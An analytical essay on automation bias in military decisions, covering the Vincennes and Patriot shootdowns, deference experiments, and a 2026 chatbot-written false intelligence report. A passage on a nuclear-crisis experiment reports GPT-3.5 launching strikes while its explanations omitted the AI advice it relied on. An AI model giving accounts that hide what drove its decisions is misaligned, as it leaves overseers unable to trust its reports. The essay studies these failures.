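Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, while only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner was sending Mode III, but an operator on the Vincennes reported a Mode II code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had set his equipment to query the area around the Bandar Abbas airfield. The setting followed the airliner only if he moved it by hand, so he may have picked up a reply from another aircraft near the airfield.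 The crew changed the airliner's label from "unidentified assumed hostile" to F-14.

Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft. It was closing at five or six miles a minute and didn't answer his warnings, and he wanted to fire before it came much closer than ten miles. At 10:23:45 it was about 15 nautical miles away, and the altitudes Rogers had received until then were correct. Then the sailor responsible for passing on track information began falsely reporting that the aircraft was descending. Rogers gave the order to fire at 10:24:05. Crowe estimated that Rogers made the decision 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report.

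The recorded data contradict the crew's understanding of events on almost every point. The figures below come from Crowe's review and two Los Angeles Times summaries of the inquiry, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* and *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

| | Recorded data | The crew's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, above 13,000 feet at the time of firing | Descending from about 11,000 feet |
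| Speed | 400–475 mph | That of a fighter |
| Transponder | Mode III only | Mode II as well |
| Position | Inside a civil air corridor 20 miles wide | Suspiciously far (3–4 miles) from the centre line |

### Why the crew saw a fighter

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role". Some of the crew fitted new information to the attack they already expected, and his report called this "scenario fulfillment". A sailor who is sure he is watching an F-14 on an attack run expects its altitude to fall, and may hear or report that it is falling when the screen shows it rising.

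Agreement among the crew made the error look better supported than it was. Three others backed the report of a descent, but Crowe was not sure that they had reached that view independently. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody pursued the suggestion. The crew of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, but only seconds before the Vincennes fired. Neither the officer's suggestion nor the frigate's assessment reached the captain in a form he could use.

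The equipment's design made misreading easier. The large screen in front of the captain didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display during a gun battle. Some later analysts add that the system changed the airliner's track number partway through the engagement and that the old number went to a descending American aircraft. Anyone who asked for the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong plane. Nobody has proved that this happened. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues more broadly that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contributed to both the Vincennes and the Patriot disasters. That seems fair for the Vincennes, though it doesn't explain why several people reported a descent that no recorded data showed.

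Crowe doubted that the altitude error mattered. He wrote that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked, and that Rogers had too little time to resolve every ambiguity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Rogers thought an attack 30% likely before the last reports, that a descent is three times as likely from an attacker as from an airliner that has just taken off, and that a climb is three times as likely from the airliner. A report of a descent would raise his estimate to about 56%, while a correct report of a climb would lower it to 12.5%. A captain who fires when an attack is more likely than not would fire after the first report but not after the second. With these numbers, Crowe can be right only if Rogers would have fired even at 12.5%.

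That is possible, because the crew had to treat any unidentified aircraft as hostile until they had evidence that it was not. But in that case only a different presumption or a greater distance from the airfield could have saved the airliner, not a better display or a calmer crew. Crowe was also not a neutral judge. He had given the press the first account of the flight, which was wrong, and in 1992 he acknowledged on television that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters.

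### How Patriot chose its targets

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar measures a target's speed, height and course, and its software compares these with stored profiles of ballistic missiles, aircraft and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The system also queries the target's transponder. The crew sits in a windowless vehicle and sees the resulting classification as a symbol on a screen.

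In semi-automatic mode, the software recommends an engagement and a crew member must order it, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires by itself unless somebody stops it, which puts a human on the loop. Automatic mode is meant mainly for ballistic missiles, which may leave too little time for a person to approve each shot.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its course and descent matched Patriot's profile of an anti-radiation missile, and its transponder gave no friendly reply. The British board of inquiry thought the transponder had probably failed and found the missile profile far too broad. The Patriot battery also lacked some of its communications equipment and could not easily check the track with its headquarters. The Patriot crew had about a minute to act and believed a missile was coming at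 them, so they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

According to the board, Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft was about to change course. Waiting would have been very dangerous if the target had been a missile, and the crew had no quick way to find out whether it was.

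On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, later reconstructed the incident. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries had kept their launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before anything could fire. When a false ballistic-missile track appeared, an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready, so a person had taken the last step before the launch without knowing it.

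### Errors among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, examined Patriot's performance in Iraq. The board still considered the system a "substantial success", according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. But the board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

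Of the 11 targets Patriot is known to have destroyed, two (about 18%) were friendly aircraft, even though it shot down only one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,500 sorties. As with missile warnings, when real attacks are rare, a large share of alarms can be false even if the error rate is very low.

The Board found that the transponder system for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that Patriot could not combine its own radar data with data from other sensors. SpaceNews reported that the Board wanted operators to have more control over what Patriot engaged. Exercises had already exposed the identification problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board calling the failure "not exactly a surprise" and notes that it was puzzled that nobody had shown the resolve to fix the problem robustly.

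John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's own study of what had gone wrong with the crews. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces their unwarranted trust in the system to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated parts of the job without working out what would be left for people to do, and the Army then used automation to justify less training and experience. In training, crews mostly practised standard sequences until they could perform them quickly. They had little practice at spotting implausible classifications, and few had seen how the software failed, so in Hawley's view they didn't know enough about the system to tell when to doubt it.

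### Why a reliable machine makes a poor training partner

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which was mainly about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The person is left with the hardest cases, the ones the designers could not automate.

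Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and people lose skills they don't use. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it by hand, and those who have only watched a screen have little of that knowledge. Bainbridge pointed out that early automated plants depended on staff who had learned the work manually, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Experiments since the 1940s had also shown that even a motivated person can't pay close attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which very little happens. If the machine decides faster than a person can, or by methods a person can't follow, the operator can judge only whether the result looks reasonable.

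She concluded that the most successful automation, where people rarely need to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. Armed forces are tempted to spend less on training instead, because the money saved on crews helps pay for the machine.

This doesn't mean that a less reliable machine would be safer. Suppose that a system misidentifies one friendly aircraft in 10,000 and an alert crew catches 80% of the errors, so that two aircraft in every 100,000 are lost. Better software then cuts misidentifications to one in 100,000, but the crew, which almost never sees one now, catches only 30%. Losses fall to 0.7 in every 100,000. That is a real improvement, but a planner who assumed that the crew would stay as alert as before would have expected 0.2, and would have overestimated the safety of the system by a factor of three and a half. (The rates are made up, although experimenters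 have measured how readily people defer to a machine.)

### The remedies

The remedies of 1988 were mostly meant to help operators understand what the system was showing them. Frank Carlucci, the defense secretary, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just before firing. That measure would have applied to the false report of a descent, though the officer would have had 20 or 30 seconds to check it.

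The remedies after 2003 aimed to make operators question the system. They included tighter rules for engaging supposed anti-radiation missiles, better identification of friendly aircraft, more operator control and the training Hawley recommended, with realistic scenarios in which the system is sometimes wrong. Training crews simply to trust the data more would have helped on the Vincennes but made the Patriot errors worse. Crews in both cases needed to know which data to trust. They needed to know, for instance, that Aegis measured altitude well and that the flight profile Patriot used to identify missiles could also fit a descending jet.

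The quickest remedy, keeping the launchers on standby, was supposed to put a person back in control after the loss of the Tornado, but it failed when Patriot killed White ten days later. Later remedies are harder to judge because comparable conditions have been rare. To show with 95% confidence that the changes had even halved the 2003 error rate, the Army would need about 123,000 friendly sorties without a loss, three times as many as in the whole invasion.

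In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 that was preparing to land on its carrier. Both aviators ejected safely. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the navy's investigators found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. This suggests that a service can adopt the right remedy after a disaster and then let it lapse, since training has to be repeated for every new crew and competes with other demands on a ship's time.

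### Kuwait, March 2026

At about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and announced an investigation, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, still lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause.

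Within two days of the shootdown, unnamed sources told reporters that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had probably shot down the three US F-15Es. Many people had first assumed that a ground-based missile system was responsible, which would have made the case a close parallel to Patriot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites a former fighter pilot who thought the crews' survival pointed to small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* found this explanation consistent with the damage to one of the jets but could not confirm it. CENTCOM declined to comment.

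If those reports are right, a person in a cockpit probably made the final decision. The public doesn't know whether he chose the targets himself or a controller on the ground assigned them, whether software had labelled the tracks as hostile, or whether the F-15Es' transponders were working. The former pilot said that pilots normally query the transponder and, if no friendly reply comes, identify the aircraft by eye. Nobody has said publicly which of those steps failed. Neither official account mentions AI, and a frightened pilot could have made this mistake without it, though New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* draws a lesson about AI from the incident.

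Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports that three Iranian airmen said on state television in June that their raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They had an obvious interest in claiming credit, and they placed the raid on the second day of the war, whereas the shootdown happened on the morning of the third. Some confusion is still easy to believe, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before the shootdown. Kuwaiti forces, like the crew of the Vincennes, therefore had good reason to expect an attack.

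The incident is therefore poor evidence about the remedies adopted after 2003. It might show that identification procedures still break down between allies under attack, but it can't show whether better-trained supervisors of automated weapons would have done better.

### Why neither disaster widened a war

In 2003 the victims and the people who fired were on the same side. Britain could send investigators, read the Americans' records and interview the crew, and it had no reason to suspect that Washington wanted to kill its airmen. The same was true of the United States and Kuwait in 2026. Investigators can learn a good deal from losses between allies about how machines and crews fail, but very little about how a rival would respond to such a loss.

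Iran's government called the shootdown of the airliner a massacre and complained to the United Nations, but it did not widen the war. Two weeks later it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution that it had resisted for a year. Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of fighting and had lost several ships to the US Navy that April. Many historians think its leaders believed the Americans had shot down the airliner deliberately, and took this as a sign that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. If so, Iran was pushed towards peace by mistaking an accident for a threat. A stronger country with the same belief might have retaliated. Some investigators have suspected that the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie that December was Iranian revenge, although the court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer.

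A hotline might not have persuaded Tehran that the shootdown was an accident. On the first day, Crowe announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 mph outside its normal corridor. He seems to have believed this, because the information came from his own forces. But Iranian air traffic controllers knew the flight's route, so the same account would have sounded like a lie over a hotline. Washington needed the ship's recorded data to explain the accident truthfully, and it did not publish the corrected findings until 19 August, almost seven weeks after the shootdown.

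The Americans had also tried to set rules for encounters in advance. In September 1987 they reissued a notice telling aircraft in the Gulf to listen on certain frequencies and identify themselves when challenged. Iran had never agreed to this procedure, and nobody had rehearsed it with the airlines. Crowe blamed the airliner's crew for not answering. But the Vincennes sent some of its warnings on the military distress frequency, which a civil airliner can't receive. A pilot who hears a challenge to an "unidentified" aircraft on the civil distress frequency may also not realise it is meant for him.

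A third Patriot incident shows how quickly a machine's error can draw a forceful response, even between allies. On 24 March 2003, the day after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16 as a target. The aircraft's equipment warned the pilot that a radar was preparing to guide a missile at him, and he destroyed the radar. Like the Patriot crew the night before, he was defending himself against what looked like an enemy. The exchange ended there because both sides answered to the same commanders, who could order them to stop.

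## Experiments on whether people overrule a machine

Petrov doubted his computer in 1983 and the Patriot crews trusted theirs in 2003, but two cases can't show which response is more common. To measure that, researchers give many people the same task, supply advice that is sometimes wrong, and count how many follow it. They need to count both wrong advice that people follow (automation bias) and correct advice that people reject (algorithm aversion), because someone who ignored every recommendation would avoid the first mistake only by often making the second.

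### Identifying aircraft at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, including the United States. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education. They took the test in 2022, and the cadets took the same test in May 2025.

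Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had a guide to the wing taper, wing tips and tail to look for. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten further rounds. The first five of these showed partly obscured features, and the last five completely hid one feature.

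After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the AI or analyst either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

The researchers scored only the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft for themselves. Switching an answer to match wrong advice counted as automation bias, and failing to switch to match correct advice counted as algorithm aversion.

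| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias, share of those rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm aversion, share of those rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures for automation bias look low partly because the AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. On both measures, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public. The paper's text and tables give different rates for how often people changed their answers overall, but in both, cadets changed theirs roughly 40% less often than the public.

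Kahn and colleagues also conclude that reducing automation bias does not by itself reduce algorithm aversion, since the two groups hardly differed in aversion. That is plausible, because people can learn to spot bad advice without becoming more willing to accept good advice. But the aversion figures are hard to interpret. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four-ninths of them, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with advice. The 516 rounds in the table must therefore include nearly all of these, whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

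This could hide a difference between the groups. If the AI was right exactly half the time and first answers were as accurate as in practice, the cadets accepted about half of the corrections they needed (29 of 59) and the public about a fifth (78 of 382). This rough estimate suggests that the cadets were less prone to both errors. The published percentages therefore don't show that the two errors need separate remedies.

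### Why the cadets did better

The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice, whereas most cadets could rely on their own judgment. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and AI chatbots became common in between. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, all as volunteers.

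The researchers suspect that West Point's training in military decisions and in AI explains the result, though they say they cannot prove it. General knowledge of AI probably doesn't explain it. Cadets scored much higher on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), but scores did not predict who followed wrong advice.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), later published in *International Studies Quarterly*, had suggested that knowledge of AI matters more. The 702 young people came from its survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The chance that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20% among those with the least AI background, peaked at 25% as background rose, then fell to 16% among those with the most. The paper's explanation is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a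 little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it looks. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a low rate of change could mean good judgement or stubbornness. The fall at the top of the index also depends on few people, since three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. RealKM (2025), summarising two other studies with 240 and 452 participants, links greater AI literacy to overestimating one's own performance. A general course on AI may therefore do little to protect an operator.

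The cadets also responded to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be in a real unit if the testing was sound, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it gave the cadets unearned confidence.

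### A nuclear warning that the evidence does not support

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* describes two experiments modelled on Petrov's situation. It is a summary of an undergraduate thesis, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum rather than in a journal.

In the first experiment, 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, but Tao had set the assessments in advance.

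After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group saw the AI do well every time. A second group saw it make one obvious error, rating a low-risk crisis as very dangerous. A third group had no AI.

In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people whose AI had never failed, 31.4% launched the strike, compared with 8.8% of people without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen theirs fail.

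With 113 people, those percentages correspond to roughly 11, 3 and 4 launches. An AI that looked dependable probably raised the launch rate, but the true increase could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

The AI supposedly used the same 25 indicators that participants could read themselves, so its warning gave them no new sensor data. Participants might still have reasoned that an adviser that had already made four good assessments could weigh the indicators better than they could. That would be an understandable mistake here, and they might have made it with a human adviser too. Tao acknowledges that the experiment had no comparison group that received human advice.

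The most useful result is that a single failure in training brought launches back to about the level without AI. An armed force could copy this cheaply by staging failures in exercises, much as Hawley recommended for Patriot crews. However, the decisive fifth crisis tested only an unjustified warning, so participants who had learned to check the AI would have behaved the same way as those who had simply learned to ignore it. Telling these groups apart would also require a crisis in which the AI correctly detects an attack that most people miss.

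The second experiment gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten runs for each model in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI that had never failed, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation did not mention the advice and described the indicators as alarming. A second language model is therefore a doubtful check on the first if it reads the first one's output, and its explanation may not mention that it relied on that output.

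Ten runs per condition is a very small sample, and both models are now old. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that newer models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of simulated crises, but those models were playing a war game rather than assessing another system's warning.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the highest rates of deference, from one experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 people online. Participants played drone operators and saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

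A robot partner, which had told participants it could make mistakes, then disagreed with their identification in half of the 12 rounds, chosen at random, and agreed in the rest. Participants could change their identification before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% and 66.7% of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second, which is worse than guessing.

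Participants were selective about changing their answers. Those who gave way had been less sure of their first answer than those who held firm (49 against 66 on a 100-point scale in the first experiment), and participants were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. They never learned whether they or the robot had been correct. A robot that was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the participant's, would disagree with someone who was right 72% of the time in about four rounds out of 12. In about one session in six, it would disagree in six or more rounds just by chance. Participants therefore had little chance of noticing that the advice was random.

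The results differ greatly from those of the aircraft test, even allowing for differences in scoring and participants. People identifying aircraft could compare the wings and tail with a guide, but the drone operators had only their memory of something they had seen for less than a second. This suggests that willingness to disagree with the machine depends heavily on having independent evidence, so telling operators to be more sceptical will not help much if they have nothing to check the machine against.

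The robot's appearance had very little effect on how often people changed their answers. A life-sized robot persuaded people no more than an animated one on a screen. People changed 67.9% of the identifications contradicted by a humanoid figure that spoke and gestured, and 65.1% of those contradicted by a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box. Making a machine's display plainer is therefore a weak safeguard against people deferring to it.

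### Deference to human advisers

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 62 American military cadets over three months of command exercises. A robot assisted 41 of them and a human assisted the other 21. The cadets then chose one of five answers to a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. After written advice to minimise total deaths at the civilians' expense, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed it again when the next piece of advice favoured the civilians.

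This study appeared about six months before the West Point paper, which describes its results as "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". That claim holds only in the narrow sense that Tossell and colleagues could measure influence but could not count errors, because their dilemma had no correct answer.

The results for robot and human were nearly identical, and the West Point cadets likewise changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be deference to any adviser who seems competent. If so, replacing the software with a staff officer would not make a commander any more independent. Software carries an extra danger because every unit that uses the same program may receive the same wrong advice at the same time, while human analysts tend to make different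 mistakes.

### Time pressure, stakes and explanations

Time pressure seems to favour whichever opinion came first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which tested emergency-medicine staff, also reviews two earlier experiments on this question. People who received a recommendation at the start of a task were less likely to depart from it when they were short of time. Those who had already made their own decision were more likely to accept a later recommendation when they had more time.

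In the aircraft and drone experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice. A Patriot crew saw the machine's classification first, so the experiments may understate how often such a crew would defer to it. A display could hide the classification until the operator had made a quick judgement. That would add seconds, and the same review mentions an experiment in which early recommendations seemed to give a better balance between speed and accuracy. *From Text to Trust* (2025) cites other evidence that hurried people may follow AI suggestions blindly, which makes them faster but less accurate.

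*Raising the Stakes* (2025) measured how often people kept a correct answer when an AI gave wrong advice, a measure also used in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). Participants with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to keep fewer of their correct answers. This was a tendency, not a firm finding, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which higher stakes made people warier of algorithms. The tendency still shows why longer deliberation is not proof of a better check, since people can spend the extra time talking themselves out of a correct answer.

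Some kinds of explanation help. *From Text to Trust* describes an experiment in which the software highlighted only the parts of its explanation that matched the user's own reasoning, and this reduced over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which the most effective designs pushed people to verify the output independently, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. An operator who reads a persuasive explanation still has the system as the only source, as GPT-3.5's accounts of its launches illustrate.

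### How often a person should disagree

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. How often a person disagrees with the machine, and how often they are right when they do, determine whether their interventions improve on the machine acting alone.

Imagine software that labels 1,000 aircraft as hostile and is right about 900 of them. An operator can overrule any label and so stop the shot. Each correct intervention removes an error, and each mistaken one adds an error, so

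aircraft handled correctly = 900 + correct interventions − mistaken interventions.

The operator and software together outperform the software alone only if the operator is right in more than half of the interventions. The software makes 100 errors, so an operator who intervenes 200 times or more cannot improve the total, however skilled. If the software made only 10 errors, the limit would fall to 20.

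The table compares three imaginary operators. In the last column, shooting down a harmless aircraft counts as nine times as bad as letting an attacker through.

| Operator | Correct interventions | Mistaken interventions | Aircraft handled correctly | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Selective | 50 | 30 | 920 | 480 |
| Suspicious | 80 | 120 | 860 | 300 |

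The suspicious operator makes the pair less accurate than the machine alone but results in the least total harm, because the extra mistakes are mostly missed attackers and the extra corrections prevent wrongful shots. With the harms weighted this way, an intervention is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of being right. If a missed attacker were nine times as bad as a wrongful shot, that threshold would rise to 90%, and the operator who accepts every label would be the best of the three.

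A commander therefore can't use the software's accuracy alone to decide how suspicious of it operators should be. Two countries that fear different mistakes could give their operators opposite instructions about the same software, and both could be acting reasonably. Neither instruction makes an operator better at recognising which labels are wrong, which is possible only with evidence or knowledge that the software lacks.

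### From an experiment to a commander with minutes to decide

The exact percentages in these experiments are unlikely to apply to a commander in a crisis. In the aircraft and drone tests, the advice was wrong about half the time, so anyone who could do better than chance on their own should have ignored it. Military software that is right 99% of the time deserves much more deference, while missile attack alarms deserve less because almost all of them are false. Someone who deferred to the machine equally in all three cases would make serious mistakes in at least one.

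Participants also had little to lose. The West Point cadets earned a bonus of 0.1% of the available course points for completing a survey that typically took 12 minutes. Tao gives reasons why people might overrule a machine more or less often when the stakes are real. Leaders might put more effort into checking a warning, and might be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But stress and complexity could make checking harder, and months or years of good service could give a machine far more credibility than four successful rounds.

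Long use may also weaken the independent judgement that the operator is supposed to supply. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the experimenters removed it. Switching off a suspect system therefore may not restore the operator's original judgement.

The largest gap in the experiments is that they leave out the chain of command. Participants decided alone, and no superior would punish them for stopping a justified attack. A commander has subordinates who filter the information, colleagues who may already have accepted the machine's assessment, and standing orders about when to fire. Kahn and colleagues point out that orders might require personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who obeyed such an order would make the same error as one with automation bias, but training individuals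 to be sceptical would not correct it.

Comparisons within an experiment are a better guide than the rates. They give some reason to think that independent evidence and practice with a failing system would help a commander, though nobody has shown how much. The European Leadership Network (2026) has built a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis to examine how human and machine biases interact, and the West Point researchers propose laboratory experiments with teams. A useful team experiment would include a senior officer who wants an answer and a junior officer who has noticed that the machine is wrong.

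## The AI-written report on a Chinese ship, 2026

Participants in the experiments knew whether a machine or a person was advising them, but in spring 2026 American officers apparently acted on an intelligence report without knowing that a chatbot had supplied its main finding. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They wrote that during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials rechecked the intelligence, found that the claim about the cargo was wrong, and called off the boarding.

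### What the sources said

Everything the public knows about the incident comes from CNN's anonymous sources, who did not all confirm the same details. The table is based on two of the more detailed retellings, Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* and Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*.

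| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Similar AI errors had happened elsewhere in US intelligence | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
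| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | CNN could not find out |

Some retellings make the evidence look stronger than it is. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the two quoted phrases to two people, but CNN attributes both to one source, in wording that Drudge Retort's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship* (2026) reproduces. Accounts also differ on who found the error. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", and Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026) credits an analyst at Special Operations Command, where the false report came from. CNN mentions only "officials" and does not explain why they looked again.

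Neither the Pentagon nor the special operations headquarters in Hawaii, where the original intelligence came from, answered CNN's questions. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* reports that the Pentagon had not replied to another request by the time of publication. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), published in October, still relied on CNN alone and mentioned no official confirmation, denial, inquiry or change of procedure. The US and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents within days of CNN's report, but no official has publicly linked the two.

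The silence is hard to interpret, because the details would probably be classified whether or not CNN had them right. Four sources agreed on the central event, so it probably happened roughly as they described. Congress could investigate, but it would rely partly on what the Pentagon told it. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) notes that the department now also uses AI to write some of the reports that Congress requires, and that it is unclear how anyone checks them.

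### How the error reached the commanders

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write the finding up as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, military decision-makers are used to treating this type of document as reliable.

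If the chatbot really used secret intercepts, it probably ran on a classified government network, since putting them into a public chatbot would have been a serious security breach. The underlying model could still have been commercial. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) describes a Pentagon statement of 1 May that eight companies had agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

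People were in the loop throughout. An analyst asked the question and sent out the answer, and other people planned the boarding and launched aircraft. But people later in this sequence had less to check the claim against. The analyst could have read the manifest, but the commanders had a finished report. It looked like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and they treated it as accurate.

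The commanders thought they were relying on a colleague, so automation bias is a poor description of their mistake. It may describe the analyst's mistake, but TechRadar's *It almost started a war* points out that nobody has said whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error, or what checks the report went through.

Several people reading the same report do not amount to several checks. Suppose that three people handle a false claim in turn, and that each has a 70% chance of catching it by comparing it with the raw sources. If their mistakes are independent, the claim gets past all three only about 3% of the time (0.3³). Now suppose that the second and third see only the finished report, which gives each of them a 10% chance of noticing anything wrong. The claim gets through 24% of the time. If the first person also trusts the chatbot and has only a 10% chance, it gets through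 73% of the time, with three people still in the loop. (These rates are invented.)

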